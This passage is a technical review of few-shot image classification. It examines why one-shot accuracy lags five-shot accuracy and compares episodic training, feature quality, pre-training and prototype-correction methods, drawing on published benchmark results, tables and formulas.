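Chen and colleagues got more mixed results in a broader test, training on eight image collections and testing on ten, using tasks with varying numbers of classes and images. Adding episodic training raised accuracy by 12.5 points on handwritten characters and 11.9 on aircraft. It lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on traffic signs and 9.5 on the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, the two collections absent from training. But accuracy also fell by about seven points on ImageNet, textures and flowers, which were all in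 the training data, so unfamiliar classes cannot fully explain the losses.

To keep the benefits of both kinds of training, the method in *Boosting Meta-Training with Base Class Information for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) continues to use the ordinary classification loss on base classes during episodic training. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) also addresses overfitting to base classes. Its method builds classifiers from components shared across episodes and encourages the components to differ from one another, so that they capture parts of classes that may recur in new ones. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

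### Overfitting to the number of shots

A network can also overfit to the number of support images per class used in training. Cao and colleagues trained prototypical networks with a 7-layer residual backbone on miniImageNet, varying this number, and tested each network on 5-way tasks.

| Shots in training | 1-shot test | 5-shot test | 10-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.65 | 68.27 | 72.29 |
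| 5 | 47.40 | 69.93 | 74.35 |
| 10 | 42.20 | 68.23 | 74.54 |
| Random, from 1 to 10 | 51.74 | 69.09 | 73.63 |

Training with ten shots instead of one lowered scores on one-shot tests by 10.45 points, while training with one shot instead of ten lowered scores on ten-shot tests by only 2.25 points.

Spread within a class does much less damage in ten-shot episodes than in one-shot episodes, so training can move class centres further apart even if this increases the spread. Cao and colleagues found that the ratio of between-class to within-class variance fell as they increased the number of training shots. The embeddings also varied in more dimensions, with more directions needed to account for 90% of their variance. Both trends appeared on three datasets and two backbones. But the measurements come from base-class images, so they do not directly show how novel classes spread out.

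The earlier two-class example shows why the best embedding depends on the number of shots. With class centres 5 apart and a variance of 1 in each of 100 coordinates, accuracy is about 75% at one shot and 96.4% at ten. Suppose another backbone puts the centres 7 apart but spreads each class over 500 coordinates, each still with a variance of 1. The squared distance between centres falls from 25% of the total within-class variance to about 10%. One-shot accuracy drops to 73%, but ten-shot accuracy rises to 97.4%, with more than a quarter fewer errors.

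Much of the damage can be reversed without retraining the backbone. When Cao and colleagues applied their transformation to the network trained with five shots, keeping only the 60 directions that best separated the base classes, one-shot accuracy rose from 47.40% to 51.93%, within a percentage point of the network trained for one-shot tasks. The embeddings therefore already contained the information needed for one-shot classification, mixed with variation that interfered with it.

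Another option is to vary the number of shots during training. In the table, the results are within a point of the best matched network at one, five and ten shots, though Cao and colleagues call them mediocre. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (2021) tested tasks in which some classes have more support images than others. On these tasks, training with random numbers of shots mostly did worse than standard episodes, even with five times as many training tasks.

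Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, found no advantage in training with the same number of shots as in evaluation. On one-shot tasks from the validation classes of CIFAR-FS, prototypical networks scored 59.85% when trained with five shots and 58.01% when trained with one. Both were trained on batches of 512 images, with eight from each class.

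Two differences from the experiments of Cao and colleagues may explain this. Laenen and Bertinetto centred the embeddings and divided them by their length before testing, which probably removed some of the spread that harms one-shot classification. They also kept the batch size fixed, so a five-shot episode gave the network about twice as many pairs of images to learn from as a one-shot episode.

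### Comparisons that episodes leave out

Episodic training compares query images only with support images. It never compares two query images, although it has labels for both. With $n$ support and $m$ query images per class, the share of same-class pairs that training uses is

$$\frac{2mn}{(m+n)(m+n-1)}$$

With 15 query images per class, the share is 39% for five support images and 12.5% for one. One-shot episodes are therefore an especially wasteful way to use labelled base-class images.

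To measure the cost, Laenen and Bertinetto replaced episodes with an older method called neighbourhood component analysis (NCA). Each image in a batch takes a turn as the query, and all the others serve as labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch, and $z_i$ and $y_i$ are the embedding and label of image $i$. The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy on novel classes. All networks have a ResNet-12 backbone, and the tuned episodes use the best of several combinations of batch size, shots and images per class.

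| Training | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, original episodes | 59.78 | 69.94 | 65.80 |
| Prototypical network, tuned episodes | 61.32 | 70.41 | 66.89 |
| NCA, no episodes | 62.55 | 72.49 | 68.35 |

NCA beat even prototypical networks trained on tuned episodes by 1.2 to 2.1 points. When Laenen and Bertinetto randomly discarded some of NCA's comparisons, its accuracy fell to about that of prototypical networks that used a similar number. For these methods, making training resemble the test had no visible benefit of its own.

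This argument is more about wasted data than overfitting. Laenen and Bertinetto compared accuracy on validation and novel classes, but not on base classes, so their results do not show whether NCA narrows the gap between base and novel classes or raises accuracy on both. They also studied only methods that do not update the weights during a task, so the criticism does not automatically apply to MAML.

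For networks that do adapt, some researchers have matched training more closely to testing. *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a distance-based classifier within every training episode, then measures its loss on that episode's support and query images. This loss is used to update both the starting weights and a matrix that adjusts the fine-tuning steps. The aim is to find starting weights that can be fine-tuned on a few images without overfitting, which the paper describes as a greater risk with fewer shots.

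Episodes are still used in 2026. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues pre-trained all their networks on them, although they cite evidence that ordinary supervised training can match or beat episodes, especially with many training classes. In their experiments, prototypical networks gained more from pre-training than Matching Networks or Relation Networks did. They suggest that class prototypes may transfer better to new kinds of image than a more flexible, learned measure of similarity. That would fit the other evidence of meta-overfitting, since a learned measure is one more thing that training can fit to the base classes. But their averages combine one-, five- and ten-shot tasks, and the advantage may be smaller with one shot, because each prototype is then just a single embedding.

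## Why do features learned on known classes serve new classes poorly?

ImageNet has a single class for commercial aeroplanes. A backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs has to separate these aircraft from everything else, but it can give a Boeing and an Airbus the same embedding without increasing its training loss. If it does, no classifier built on those embeddings can tell the two apart. Part of the accuracy gap between base and novel classes may therefore come from differences that the backbone has learned to discard.

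### Supervision collapse

Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, named this problem supervision collapse. A network loses any information that its training task does not require, including what new classes would need. They reported that prototypical networks trained on 712 ImageNet classes reached at most 50% accuracy on tasks from held-out classes, where guessing would score about 5%. An ordinary classifier whose training included the held-out classes scored 84.2% on similar tasks. Poor features cannot explain all of that difference, because the ordinary classifier also learned from far more labelled images of each class.

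The nearest neighbours of an image give more direct evidence. Doersch and colleagues used a prototypical network to embed 130 images from each of 712 base classes and 130 novel classes, then found the nine nearest neighbours of 1,000 images from the novel classes. Only about 5% of the neighbours came from the right class. That is about 40 times the rate for random picks, but 66% of the images had no neighbour from their own class, and 55.3% had at least two neighbours from the same base class. The network placed a knot among gila monsters, and a screw among buckeyes, the nuts of a kind of horse chestnut. The screw's neighbours included single buckeyes and a pile of them, which suggests that the network had matched the screw to the class "buckeye" and not to a particular picture.

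The researchers had to change the network before running this test. The standard version trained only on episodes of similar classes, such as different kinds of insects. Because it never had to compare an insect with a car, it could give both the same embedding without raising the training loss.

To partly fix this problem, Doersch and colleagues turned half of the training episodes into tasks where every image is its own class and the queries are altered copies of the support images. The network then has to preserve differences between images of the same original class. The share of novel images with at least one correct neighbour rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, and the share with two or more neighbours from one base class fell to 43.3%. Accuracy rose from 49.87% to 68.50% on handwritten characters and from 56.47% to 58.04% on aircraft, but fell slightly on fungi and flowers. Altering the images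 without relabelling them lowered accuracy on most datasets, so the gains came from the new task. These tests mostly gave the classifier several images per class, so it is unclear how much the method helps when there is only one.

### Channel bias

A backbone can also keep the right information but give it too little weight. *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examines the channels of an embedding, which are its individual coordinates. Different channels respond to different visual patterns, and the channels with large values dominate the distance between two embeddings. Training adjusts the size of these values to suit the base classes, but the sizes change too little on new classes, which the paper calls channel bias.

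For two classes $a$ and $b$, Zhang, Luo and colleagues derive an ideal weight $w$ for each channel by minimising an upper limit on the error rate:

$$w\propto\frac{|m_a-m_b|}{s_a+s_b}$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the channel's means in the two classes, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are its standard deviations. A channel should get more weight when the difference between its means is large relative to its spread within each class. Rescaling the channels this way raised the accuracy of a prototypical network trained on miniImageNet from 80.7% to 87.7%, averaged over 2-way 5-shot tasks from ten datasets. The gain was 2.6 points on miniImageNet's novel classes and 13.8 points on fungi. The calculation uses the true statistics of the novel classes, which a few-shot classifier does not have.

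A cruder correction needs no statistics. It replaces each positive channel value $z$ with

$$\phi(z)=\frac{1}{\ln^{k}(1/z+1)},\qquad k=1.3$$

which pulls small values up and so evens out the channels. If one channel is at 0.3 and another at 0.01, their ratio drops from 30 to about 4.4. Across eleven backbones, this added an average of 7.5 points on handwritten characters and 5.4 on plant diseases in 5-way 5-shot tasks, but only 1.1 on miniImageNet. When the training and test images came from the same classes, it did not help. Uneven channels are therefore not a flaw in themselves. They suit the base classes, and the trouble starts when the classes change.

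### Why most features do harm at one shot

Zhang, Luo and colleagues then removed channels altogether from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose embeddings have 2,048 channels. They tested it on 5-way 1-shot classification of aircraft models. For each task, they ranked the channels by their ideal weights and removed the least important first. With a new last layer on the frozen backbone, the error rate kept falling until only about 110 channels remained. With fine-tuning, it was lowest at about 255. About 20 channels, 1% of the total, gave about the same accuracy as all 2,048.

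The ranking again relied on the true class statistics, so a real one-shot classifier could not reproduce it. There is also no fixed set of bad channels to discard, since more than 85% of the channels were among the ten most important for at least one pair of aircraft. Only about 1% were ever among the ten with the largest values.

A small example from the same paper shows how a useful feature can lower accuracy. Two classes have means of −1 and 1 on the first channel, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On the second channel, their means are −10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that knew the class centres and used only the second channel would classify 84% of images correctly.

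| Channels used | One image per class | 500 images, nearest prototype | 500 images, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 90.83 | 95.21 | 95.20 |
| Both | 75.87 | 84.37 | 97.36 |

The second channel carries information, and with 500 images it raises the accuracy of a newly trained last layer by two points. But the channel's values are about ten times larger, so it almost completely determines which prototype is nearest. With one image per class, adding it lowers accuracy by 15 points.

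Much of this harm comes from the channels' scale. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation within a class makes the second channel help slightly, and direct calculation then gives a one-shot accuracy of about 92%. But the spread within a class can't be estimated from a single image. With dozens of images per class, extra channels no longer harmed a new last layer. They still harmed nearest-prototype classification even with hundreds, because averaging the images estimates each class's centre and ignores its spread.

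Random crops of the support images give a rough estimate of the spread. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues used five crops per image to reweight the channels, average one-shot accuracy across 11 datasets rose by 2.8 points for CLIP and 0.6 points for DINOv2.

### When tight clusters carry over to new classes

Late in ordinary classification training, the images of each base class gather closely around their class centre, while the centres stay well apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. For classes $a$ and $b$, one can measure it as

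$$V_{ab}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_a+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_b}{2\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2}$$

which approaches zero as the clusters tighten. In the earlier two-class example, with centres 5 apart and a within-class variance of 100, it is 4.

A one-shot classifier needs tight clusters, even though this clustering resembles supervision collapse. In 2022, Galanti, György and Hutter argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that the clustering can extend to new classes if they come from the same distribution as the base classes and there are enough base classes. The base classes then act like training examples drawn from a larger population of classes. With too few of them, a network can learn features that cluster only those classes.

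In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested two methods that fit a new last layer to a frozen backbone. Baseline trains the backbone in the ordinary way. Baseline++ uses cosine similarity in the last layer, both when training the backbone and when fitting the new layer, which draws the images of each class closer together. With a four-layer backbone, Baseline++ raised one-shot accuracy from 42.11% to 48.24% on miniImageNet and from 47.12% to 60.53% on the bird dataset CUB, level with most of the episodic methods they also tested. Deeper backbones reduce the spread within classes even without cosine similarity, and on CUB they largely erased the differences between methods.

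The advantage reversed when the classes changed more. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on miniImageNet and tested on CUB. According to *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019), miniImageNet's 64 base classes include only three kinds of bird, none of them in CUB. With five images per class and a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Method | miniImageNet to CUB, 5-shot |
|---|---|
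| Baseline | 65.57 |
| Baseline++ | 62.04 |
| Prototypical networks | 62.02 |
| Relation Networks | 57.71 |
| Matching Networks | 53.07 |
| MAML | 51.34 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra tightening makes the backbone less adaptable. They also attribute the Baseline's lead to its new last layer, since Matching Networks improved greatly when given one. But Baseline++ fits a new last layer too and still scored 3.5 points lower, so the features probably matter as well. The comparison has no one-shot results, and a new last layer would have much less to learn from with only one image per class.

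If the base features fit new classes poorly, changing the backbone should help most on unfamiliar kinds of image. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, found this pattern even with one labelled example per class. They fine-tuned a ResNet-12 trained on miniImageNet and compared it with nearest-prototype classification. Fine-tuning added 0.45 points on miniImageNet's novel classes, which is within the margin of error, and an average of 3.26 points across nine other datasets. Other tests found that one-shot fine-tuning made results worse. Luo, Wu and colleagues used separate learning rates for the backbone and the last layer, chosen with labelled validation data, and report that this made a considerable difference.

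### Good features against episodic training

The success of the Baseline raised the question of whether episodes were needed. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RFS, which needs no episodes, and found that it beat the best few-shot methods of the time. Self-distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an earlier copy's predictions, raised accuracy further. Training the backbone without labels also worked. But in the earlier table of benchmark scores, RFS is no better at one shot on miniImageNet than a prototypical network with the same backbone, so the case against episodes on familiar kinds of image is weaker than the paper's title implies.

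Luo, Wu and colleagues tested a range of trained backbones on nine datasets from Meta-Dataset, which includes images of aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and sketches. The table gives accuracy at choosing among five classes when each image is assigned to the class with the nearest prototype. DINO trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. ViT-B and ViT-S are vision transformers, and ViT-B is the larger of the two.

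| Backbone | Training data | Training method | 1-shot | 5-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 | miniImageNet | Prototypical episodes | 47.53 | 63.71 | 16.18 |
| ResNet-12 | miniImageNet | Ordinary classification | 51.42 | 66.96 | 15.54 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Prototypical episodes | 52.84 | 68.40 | 15.56 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Ordinary classification | 62.88 | 78.96 | 16.08 |
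| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | DINO | 61.37 | 78.30 | 16.93 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | DINO | 65.36 | 81.23 | 15.87 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | Ordinary classification | 67.61 | 80.65 | 13.04 |
| ViT-B | 400 million captioned images | CLIP | 68.68 | 83.04 | 14.36 |

With one labelled example per class, training by ordinary classification beats training on episodes by 3.89 points when both use the 64 base classes of miniImageNet, and by 10.04 points when both use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Luo, Wu and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary training separates all the classes at once, including very similar ones, while an episode contains only a few. They also found that the backbones ranked in nearly the same order whichever method then classified the images, so a backbone does not seem to need training that imitates its later use.

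### More classes, not more images per class

If base classes act like training examples, their number should matter more than the number of images in each. Luo, Wu and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on random parts of ImageNet, keeping either some of the classes or some of the images in every class. More images per class soon stopped helping. More classes kept helping, and the average error rate $E$ followed a power law in the number of classes $C$:

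$$E\approx a\,C^{-b}$$

On logarithmic scales, the plot of error against the number of classes is a nearly straight line, with a correlation of −0.999 for ordinary classification and −0.995 for prototypical networks. Each doubling of the number of classes therefore cuts errors by about the same proportion. For MoCo, only the total number of images mattered, as one would expect of a method that learns without labels.

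In the Meta-Baseline experiment on tieredImageNet, going from 64 to 351 base classes removed about 27% of one-shot mistakes. If mistakes fell as a power law, then as a rough estimate each doubling of the classes removed about 12% of them, and halving them would take about 45 times as many classes. The larger set also had more images per class, so the effect of adding classes alone may be smaller. At the estimated rate, accuracy would rise by only about two points between 48 and 64 classes, which may be why another study saw it level off in that range.

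More ImageNet training data did not help on every task. On handwritten characters and skin lesions, the error rate fell at first and then rose as the training set grew. Prototypical networks trained on other handwritten characters classify new ones with few errors, so the features learned from ImageNet must become less suited to characters as more images are added.

Higher accuracy on known classes can also come with lower accuracy on new ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues compared 36 networks trained on ImageNet with labels. On several datasets unlike ImageNet, few-shot accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy until the latter reached about 77%, then fell. ConvNeXt-L had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 83.69%, but averaged 76.62% on few-shot tasks, while the older ResNet-50 had 75.27% on ImageNet and 79.33% on the tasks. The networks also differ in design and training recipe, so supervision collapse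 is only one possible reason for the decline. Among 32 networks trained without labels, those more accurate on ImageNet were generally more accurate on few-shot tasks, and the best averaged 83.33% on those tasks.

### How far large pre-training closes the gap

In the table of backbones, one-shot accuracy rises by 21 points from the first row to the last, but the gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy narrows by less than two points. Better features therefore raise accuracy about equally in both settings. One-shot classifiers make 1.4 times as many mistakes as five-shot classifiers in the first row and 1.8 times as many in the last, so their relative disadvantage grows.

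Large-scale pre-training appears to do much better on miniImageNet. In 2022, Hu and colleagues froze a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet with DINO and classified images by nearest prototype. Accuracy was 88.8% with one image per class and 97.0% with five, a gap of 8.2 points. On the small, blurry photographs of CIFAR-FS, the same frozen network scored 59.1% and 79.8%, a gap of 20.7 points. After further training on episodes from each benchmark's base classes, the gap narrowed to 4.9 points on miniImageNet and 11.4 on CIFAR-FS.

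Newer results show the same dependence on the kind of image. The current version of Zhang, Luo and colleagues' paper, which cites work from 2025, includes 5-way tests of frozen backbones with a new last layer. The table shows results for eight of the paper's 11 datasets and the average over all 11. The ResNet-50 backbone was trained on labelled ImageNet images.

| Images | ResNet-50, 1-shot | ResNet-50, 5-shot | CLIP, 1-shot | CLIP, 5-shot | DINOv2, 1-shot | DINOv2, 5-shot |
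|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 79.17 | 93.57 | 92.76 | 98.74 | 99.79 | 99.93 |
| Birds (CUB) | 74.93 | 90.76 | 85.59 | 95.97 | 97.00 | 98.84 |
| Fungi | 50.36 | 71.47 | 53.78 | 71.64 | 70.83 | 86.62 |
| Aircraft | 40.74 | 57.37 | 65.69 | 79.29 | 66.50 | 74.70 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 69.52 | 84.71 | 62.64 | 77.94 | 64.68 | 80.42 |
| Traffic signs | 54.58 | 73.68 | 60.51 | 78.60 | 51.79 | 73.17 |
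| Skin lesions | 29.58 | 40.56 | 30.98 | 41.74 | 31.06 | 41.83 |
| Chest X-rays | 21.85 | 24.75 | 21.29 | 22.84 | 22.28 | 25.17 |
| Average of 11 datasets | 56.97 | 71.51 | 63.86 | 75.83 | 67.64 | 77.84 |

With DINOv2, one photograph of each flower or bird species gives nearly the same accuracy as five. On traffic signs, its gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy is 21 points, slightly wider than ResNet-50's, and on satellite images it does worse than ResNet-50 with either number of shots. The gap on chest X-rays is small because every score there is close to the 20% expected from guessing. On average, the gap falls from 14.5 points for ResNet-50 to 12.0 for CLIP and 10.2 for DINOv2.

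### Test classes in the pre-training data

The best of these scores may not be for new classes. A backbone pre-trained on ImageNet has already been trained on miniImageNet's test classes, and often on the test photographs themselves. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but doubt that it explains their results. They point out that CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, scored 98.1% with five images per class after the same episodic training, against 98.4% for a DINO network of similar size. This is reasonable evidence against an advantage from training on the same photographs, but little evidence against one from training on the same classes, because the huge collection of captioned web images used to train CLIP is bound to contain lions and golden retrievers.

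Labels add a further advantage. With five images per class on miniImageNet, a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet with labels scored 98.8%, against 97.0% for one pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels. Hu and colleagues treat the higher score as an unfair upper bound because the pretraining labels included the test classes.

Other benchmarks also share classes with ImageNet, including CUB, the everyday scenes of MSCOCO and the aircraft dataset, though the aircraft dataset shares only one broad class. DINOv2's far larger training set probably included many of the flowers and birds, since both are popular subjects for photographs. If so, its one-shot score on them measures how well a single labelled image picks out an existing cluster, which is easier than forming a new one.

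Hu and colleagues argue that testing on classes the backbone has already seen is a problem for comparing meta-learning methods, but not for judging how quickly a system can build a classifier from a few labels. That is fair for someone sorting holiday photographs. But the backbone cannot have seen a newly discovered beetle or an unreleased product, so a score that depends on familiar classes is likely to be too optimistic for someone with one picture of either.

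## Which remedies recover accuracy, and what do they reveal about the causes?

If a method corrects one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged, the accuracy it recovers shows roughly how much that cause mattered. In the benchmark comparisons, better features usually removed about the same share of mistakes at five shots as at one, or a larger one. A remedy for a problem specific to one-shot learning should remove a larger share at one shot than at five.

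### Adding confident guesses to the prototype

In *Prototype Rectification for Few-Shot Learning*, Liu, Song and Qin (2019) tried to correct the prototype itself. Their transductive method starts from an ordinary nearest-prototype classifier that compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

This classifier first labels all 75 query images. For each class, the method keeps the eight queries with the most confident predictions and treats these guesses as labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels. It then builds a new prototype $P'$ from the support images and the eight queries. With one shot, that makes nine embeddings $x_i$, each of length 1:

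$$P'=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{10\cos(x_i,P)}}{\sum_j e^{10\cos(x_j,P)}}$$

Here $P$ is the old prototype. The support image gets the largest weight because its similarity to $P$ is 1. If all eight queries had a similarity of 0.8, the support image would get 48% of the weight and each query 6.5%, so one wrong guess could do only limited damage.

The method also adds the same vector to every query embedding, so that the average query coincides with the average support image:

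$$\xi=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}x_i-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j\in Q}x_j$$

Liu and colleagues tested the two corrections separately, using a wide residual network as the backbone.

| Correction | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.84 | 78.64 | 69.20 | 84.31 |
| Shifted queries | 62.54 | 79.32 | 70.84 | 84.99 |
| New prototypes | 69.81 | 81.58 | 78.12 | 86.67 |
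| Both | 70.31 | 81.89 | 78.74 | 86.92 |

On miniImageNet, the new prototypes raised accuracy by 7.97 percentage points at one shot and 2.94 at five. They removed 21% of the mistakes at one shot and 14% at five. One would expect the larger reduction at one shot if error in one-image prototypes is a major cause of the mistakes.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference with an approximate lower limit on the average similarity between a prototype and the images of its class. If $m^2$ is the squared length of the class's average embedding, $V$ the within-class variance and $T$ the number of images in the prototype, the limit is

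$$\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{V/T+m^2}}$$

With $m^2$ and $V$ both 0.5, eight extra images raise the limit from 0.50 to 0.67 at one shot but only from 0.65 to 0.68 at five. But the formula assumes random images with correct labels. The method picks queries that resemble the support image, so they share some of its peculiarities. Some also belong to other classes. That is probably why a prototype made from one labelled image and eight queries with guessed labels scored 69.81%, below the 78.64% for five labelled images.

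The shift helped much less. It moves the border between two classes without changing its angle, and the angle caused most of the accuracy loss in the earlier two-class example.

### When the query batch is less helpful

A benchmark's query batch contains information that a real one may not, because it has exactly 15 images of each class and no images of anything else. In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) kept the total at 75 but drew the class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to 1. With their settings, the number of queries per class still averages 15, but with a standard deviation of about 9.

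The table gives their miniImageNet results with a ResNet-18. SimpleShot is an inductive nearest-prototype classifier, so the make-up of the batch does not affect it.

| Method | 1-shot, balanced | 1-shot, unbalanced | 5-shot, balanced | 5-shot, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | 63.0 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 69.4 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| TIM | 71.8 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
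| PT-MAP | 76.9 | 60.1 | 85.3 | 67.1 |

PT-MAP was the best method on balanced batches and the worst on unbalanced ones. When it matches queries to classes, it requires every class to receive the same total, an assumption that holds on the balanced benchmark but almost nowhere else. On the unbalanced batches, where class proportions were random, a program that gave each class exactly 15 labels could average at most about 76% accuracy, even if it recognised every image perfectly. PT-MAP reached only 70.4% with 20 labelled images per class.

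TIM has a milder form of the same assumption. It favours predictions that are confident for each image but evenly spread over the classes, by rewarding the entropy of the average prediction $\hat p$:

$$H(\hat p)=\ln N-\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,u)$$

where $u$ gives each of the $N$ classes an equal share. Veilleux and colleagues replaced this with a generalised entropy that penalises moderate imbalance less, and their version scored 67.4% and 82.5% on the unbalanced batches.

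Prototype rectification pseudo-labels eight queries per class regardless of class size, so if a class has only four, at least half of its pseudo-labels are wrong. Even so, when class sizes were unequal, its lead over SimpleShot at one shot shrank only from 6.4 points to 4.0. At five shots, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.1. More than half of the one-shot gain therefore did not depend on equal class sizes.

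Benchmarks also assume that every query belongs to one of the support classes. When *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) dropped the assumption that the batch contains exactly those classes, all seven leading transductive methods it tested lost accuracy. In a related test, Liu and colleagues added 15 unlabelled images from each of five unrelated classes. One-shot accuracy fell from 70.31% to 64.58%, reducing the improvement from 8.47 points to 2.74. None of these methods can help someone with only one photograph to classify.

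### Why a prototype can move closer without improving much

An inductive classifier has to correct its prototypes without seeing the other queries. RestoreNet, which Xue and Wang (2020), in *One-Shot Image Classification by Learning to Restore Prototypes*, introduced, learns the correction from base classes, whose centres are known. For each base class in miniImageNet, it takes the 100 images furthest from the class centre. A small network $M$, with one hidden layer of 256 units, then learns to turn the embedding of each of these images into the class centre. On a novel class, RestoreNet averages the network's output with the original prototype:

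$$R(p)=\tfrac12M(p)+\tfrac12p$$

On the novel classes of miniImageNet, this reduced the average distance between a one-image prototype and its class centre from 1.80 to 1.08. The squared distance fell by 64%, about as much as it would from averaging nearly three random images. Yet accuracy rose only from 57.67% to 59.56%, a far smaller gain than Cao and colleagues found from adding a second support image.

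The likely explanation is that a prototype can get closer to its class centre without becoming more specific to its class. Suppose $M$ ignored its input and always returned the same point $m$, somewhere in the middle of all the classes. Every prototype would then move halfway towards $m$, and for two classes $a$ and $b$,

$$R(p_a)-R(p_b)=\tfrac12(p_a-p_b)$$

The line between the prototypes would be half as long but point in the same direction, so the border's position would improve but its angle would stay the same. In the two-class example, with $m$ midway between the class centres, the typical distance from a prototype to its class centre would fall from 10 to about 5.2, but accuracy would rise only from 75% to 78%. Averaging four support images would reduce the distance by about the same amount and raise accuracy to 91%.

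Xue and Wang provide some evidence that this is most of what RestoreNet does. They reduced the hidden layer to a single unit, which forced every output of $M$ onto one straight line in the embedding space. Such a network can encode very little about what distinguishes a malamute from a golden retriever, but it still raised accuracy by 1.31 points, over two thirds of the full network's gain. Replacing $M$ with a fixed point would be a stricter test.

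In the extreme case, a network that mapped every support image to the same central point might score well on a distance measure, but its classifier could do no better than chance.

Later methods make the correction more elaborate. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype Optimization with Neural ODE for Few-Shot Learning*, argue that a single jump is too coarse, and let the prototypes move gradually:

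$$\frac{dp}{dt}=g_\theta\big(p(t),S,t\big)$$

The path starts at the average of the support embeddings. Zhang and colleagues train the network $g_\theta$ on base-class episodes to predict the path's direction, because a direction calculated from a few labelled images would also be unreliable. But a smoother path adds no information about the class, so an inductive classifier still has only one photograph and whatever regularities it learned from the base classes.

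ProtoDiff (2023) treats the prototype's error as noise and trains a diffusion model to remove it. *VT-FSL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which ProtoDiff beats a prototypical network with the same backbone on miniImageNet, by 4.24 points at one shot and 2.95 at five. It removes 11% of the mistakes at one shot and 15% at five, which looks more like a general improvement than a specific fix for one-shot error. On tieredImageNet, the gains are 4.72 and 1.12 points, and ProtoDiff removes a larger share of the mistakes at one shot than at five. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the scores come from separate training runs.

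Prototype correction is also used in systems that must keep learning new classes without forgetting old ones. Ma'sum, Pratama and Skrjanc (2025) survey this field in *Latest Advancements Towards Catastrophic Forgetting under Data Scarcity* and distinguish corrections that rely on a training loss alone, on artificial prototypes, on calibration without training, or on a trained network.

### Borrowing from similar base classes

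Base classes can also show how a class varies, which one photograph cannot. Yang, Liu and Xu (2021), in *Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning*, found that similar classes tend to have embeddings with similar means and variances. The arctic fox and the white wolf were 97% similar on both measures, while the arctic fox and a beer bottle were 34% similar in mean and 11% in variance.

Their method takes the square root of every number in the support embedding, which makes the values less skewed. It then finds the two base classes whose centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, lie closest to the result, $\tilde x$, and estimates the new class's centre and covariance as

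$$\mu'=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2+\tilde x}{3},\qquad \Sigma'=\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}+\alpha$$

The constant $\alpha$ adds extra spread. The method draws 750 artificial embeddings per class from a normal distribution with this centre and covariance, then fits a logistic regression to the real and artificial embeddings.

Two thirds of the estimated centre comes from other classes, which sounds reckless. Let $V$ be the within-class variance and $B$ the distance from the new class's true centre to the average of the two base centres. If one ignores the fact that the support image also determines which base classes the method picks, the expected squared error is

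$$\tfrac49B^2+\tfrac19V$$

This is smaller than the one-shot error, $V$, when $B^2$ is less than $2V$. With five images per class, the borrowed centre reduces the error only if $B^2$ is less than $0.4V$, so the base classes have to be much closer to be useful.

On miniImageNet, the full method raised one-shot accuracy by 12.20 points and five-shot accuracy by 3.85. But much of this has nothing to do with borrowing:

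| Version | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | 56.37 | 79.03 |
| Square root only | 64.30 | 81.33 |
| Artificial embeddings only | 63.70 | 82.26 |
| Both | 68.57 | 82.88 |

The square root alone recovered 7.93 points of accuracy at one shot. Like feature normalisation, it stops a few large values from dominating the comparison. With it in place, the artificial embeddings added 4.27 points at one shot and 1.55 at five, removing 12% and 8% of the remaining mistakes. The embeddings therefore still help more at one shot than at five, but their one-shot gain is a third of the headline figure.

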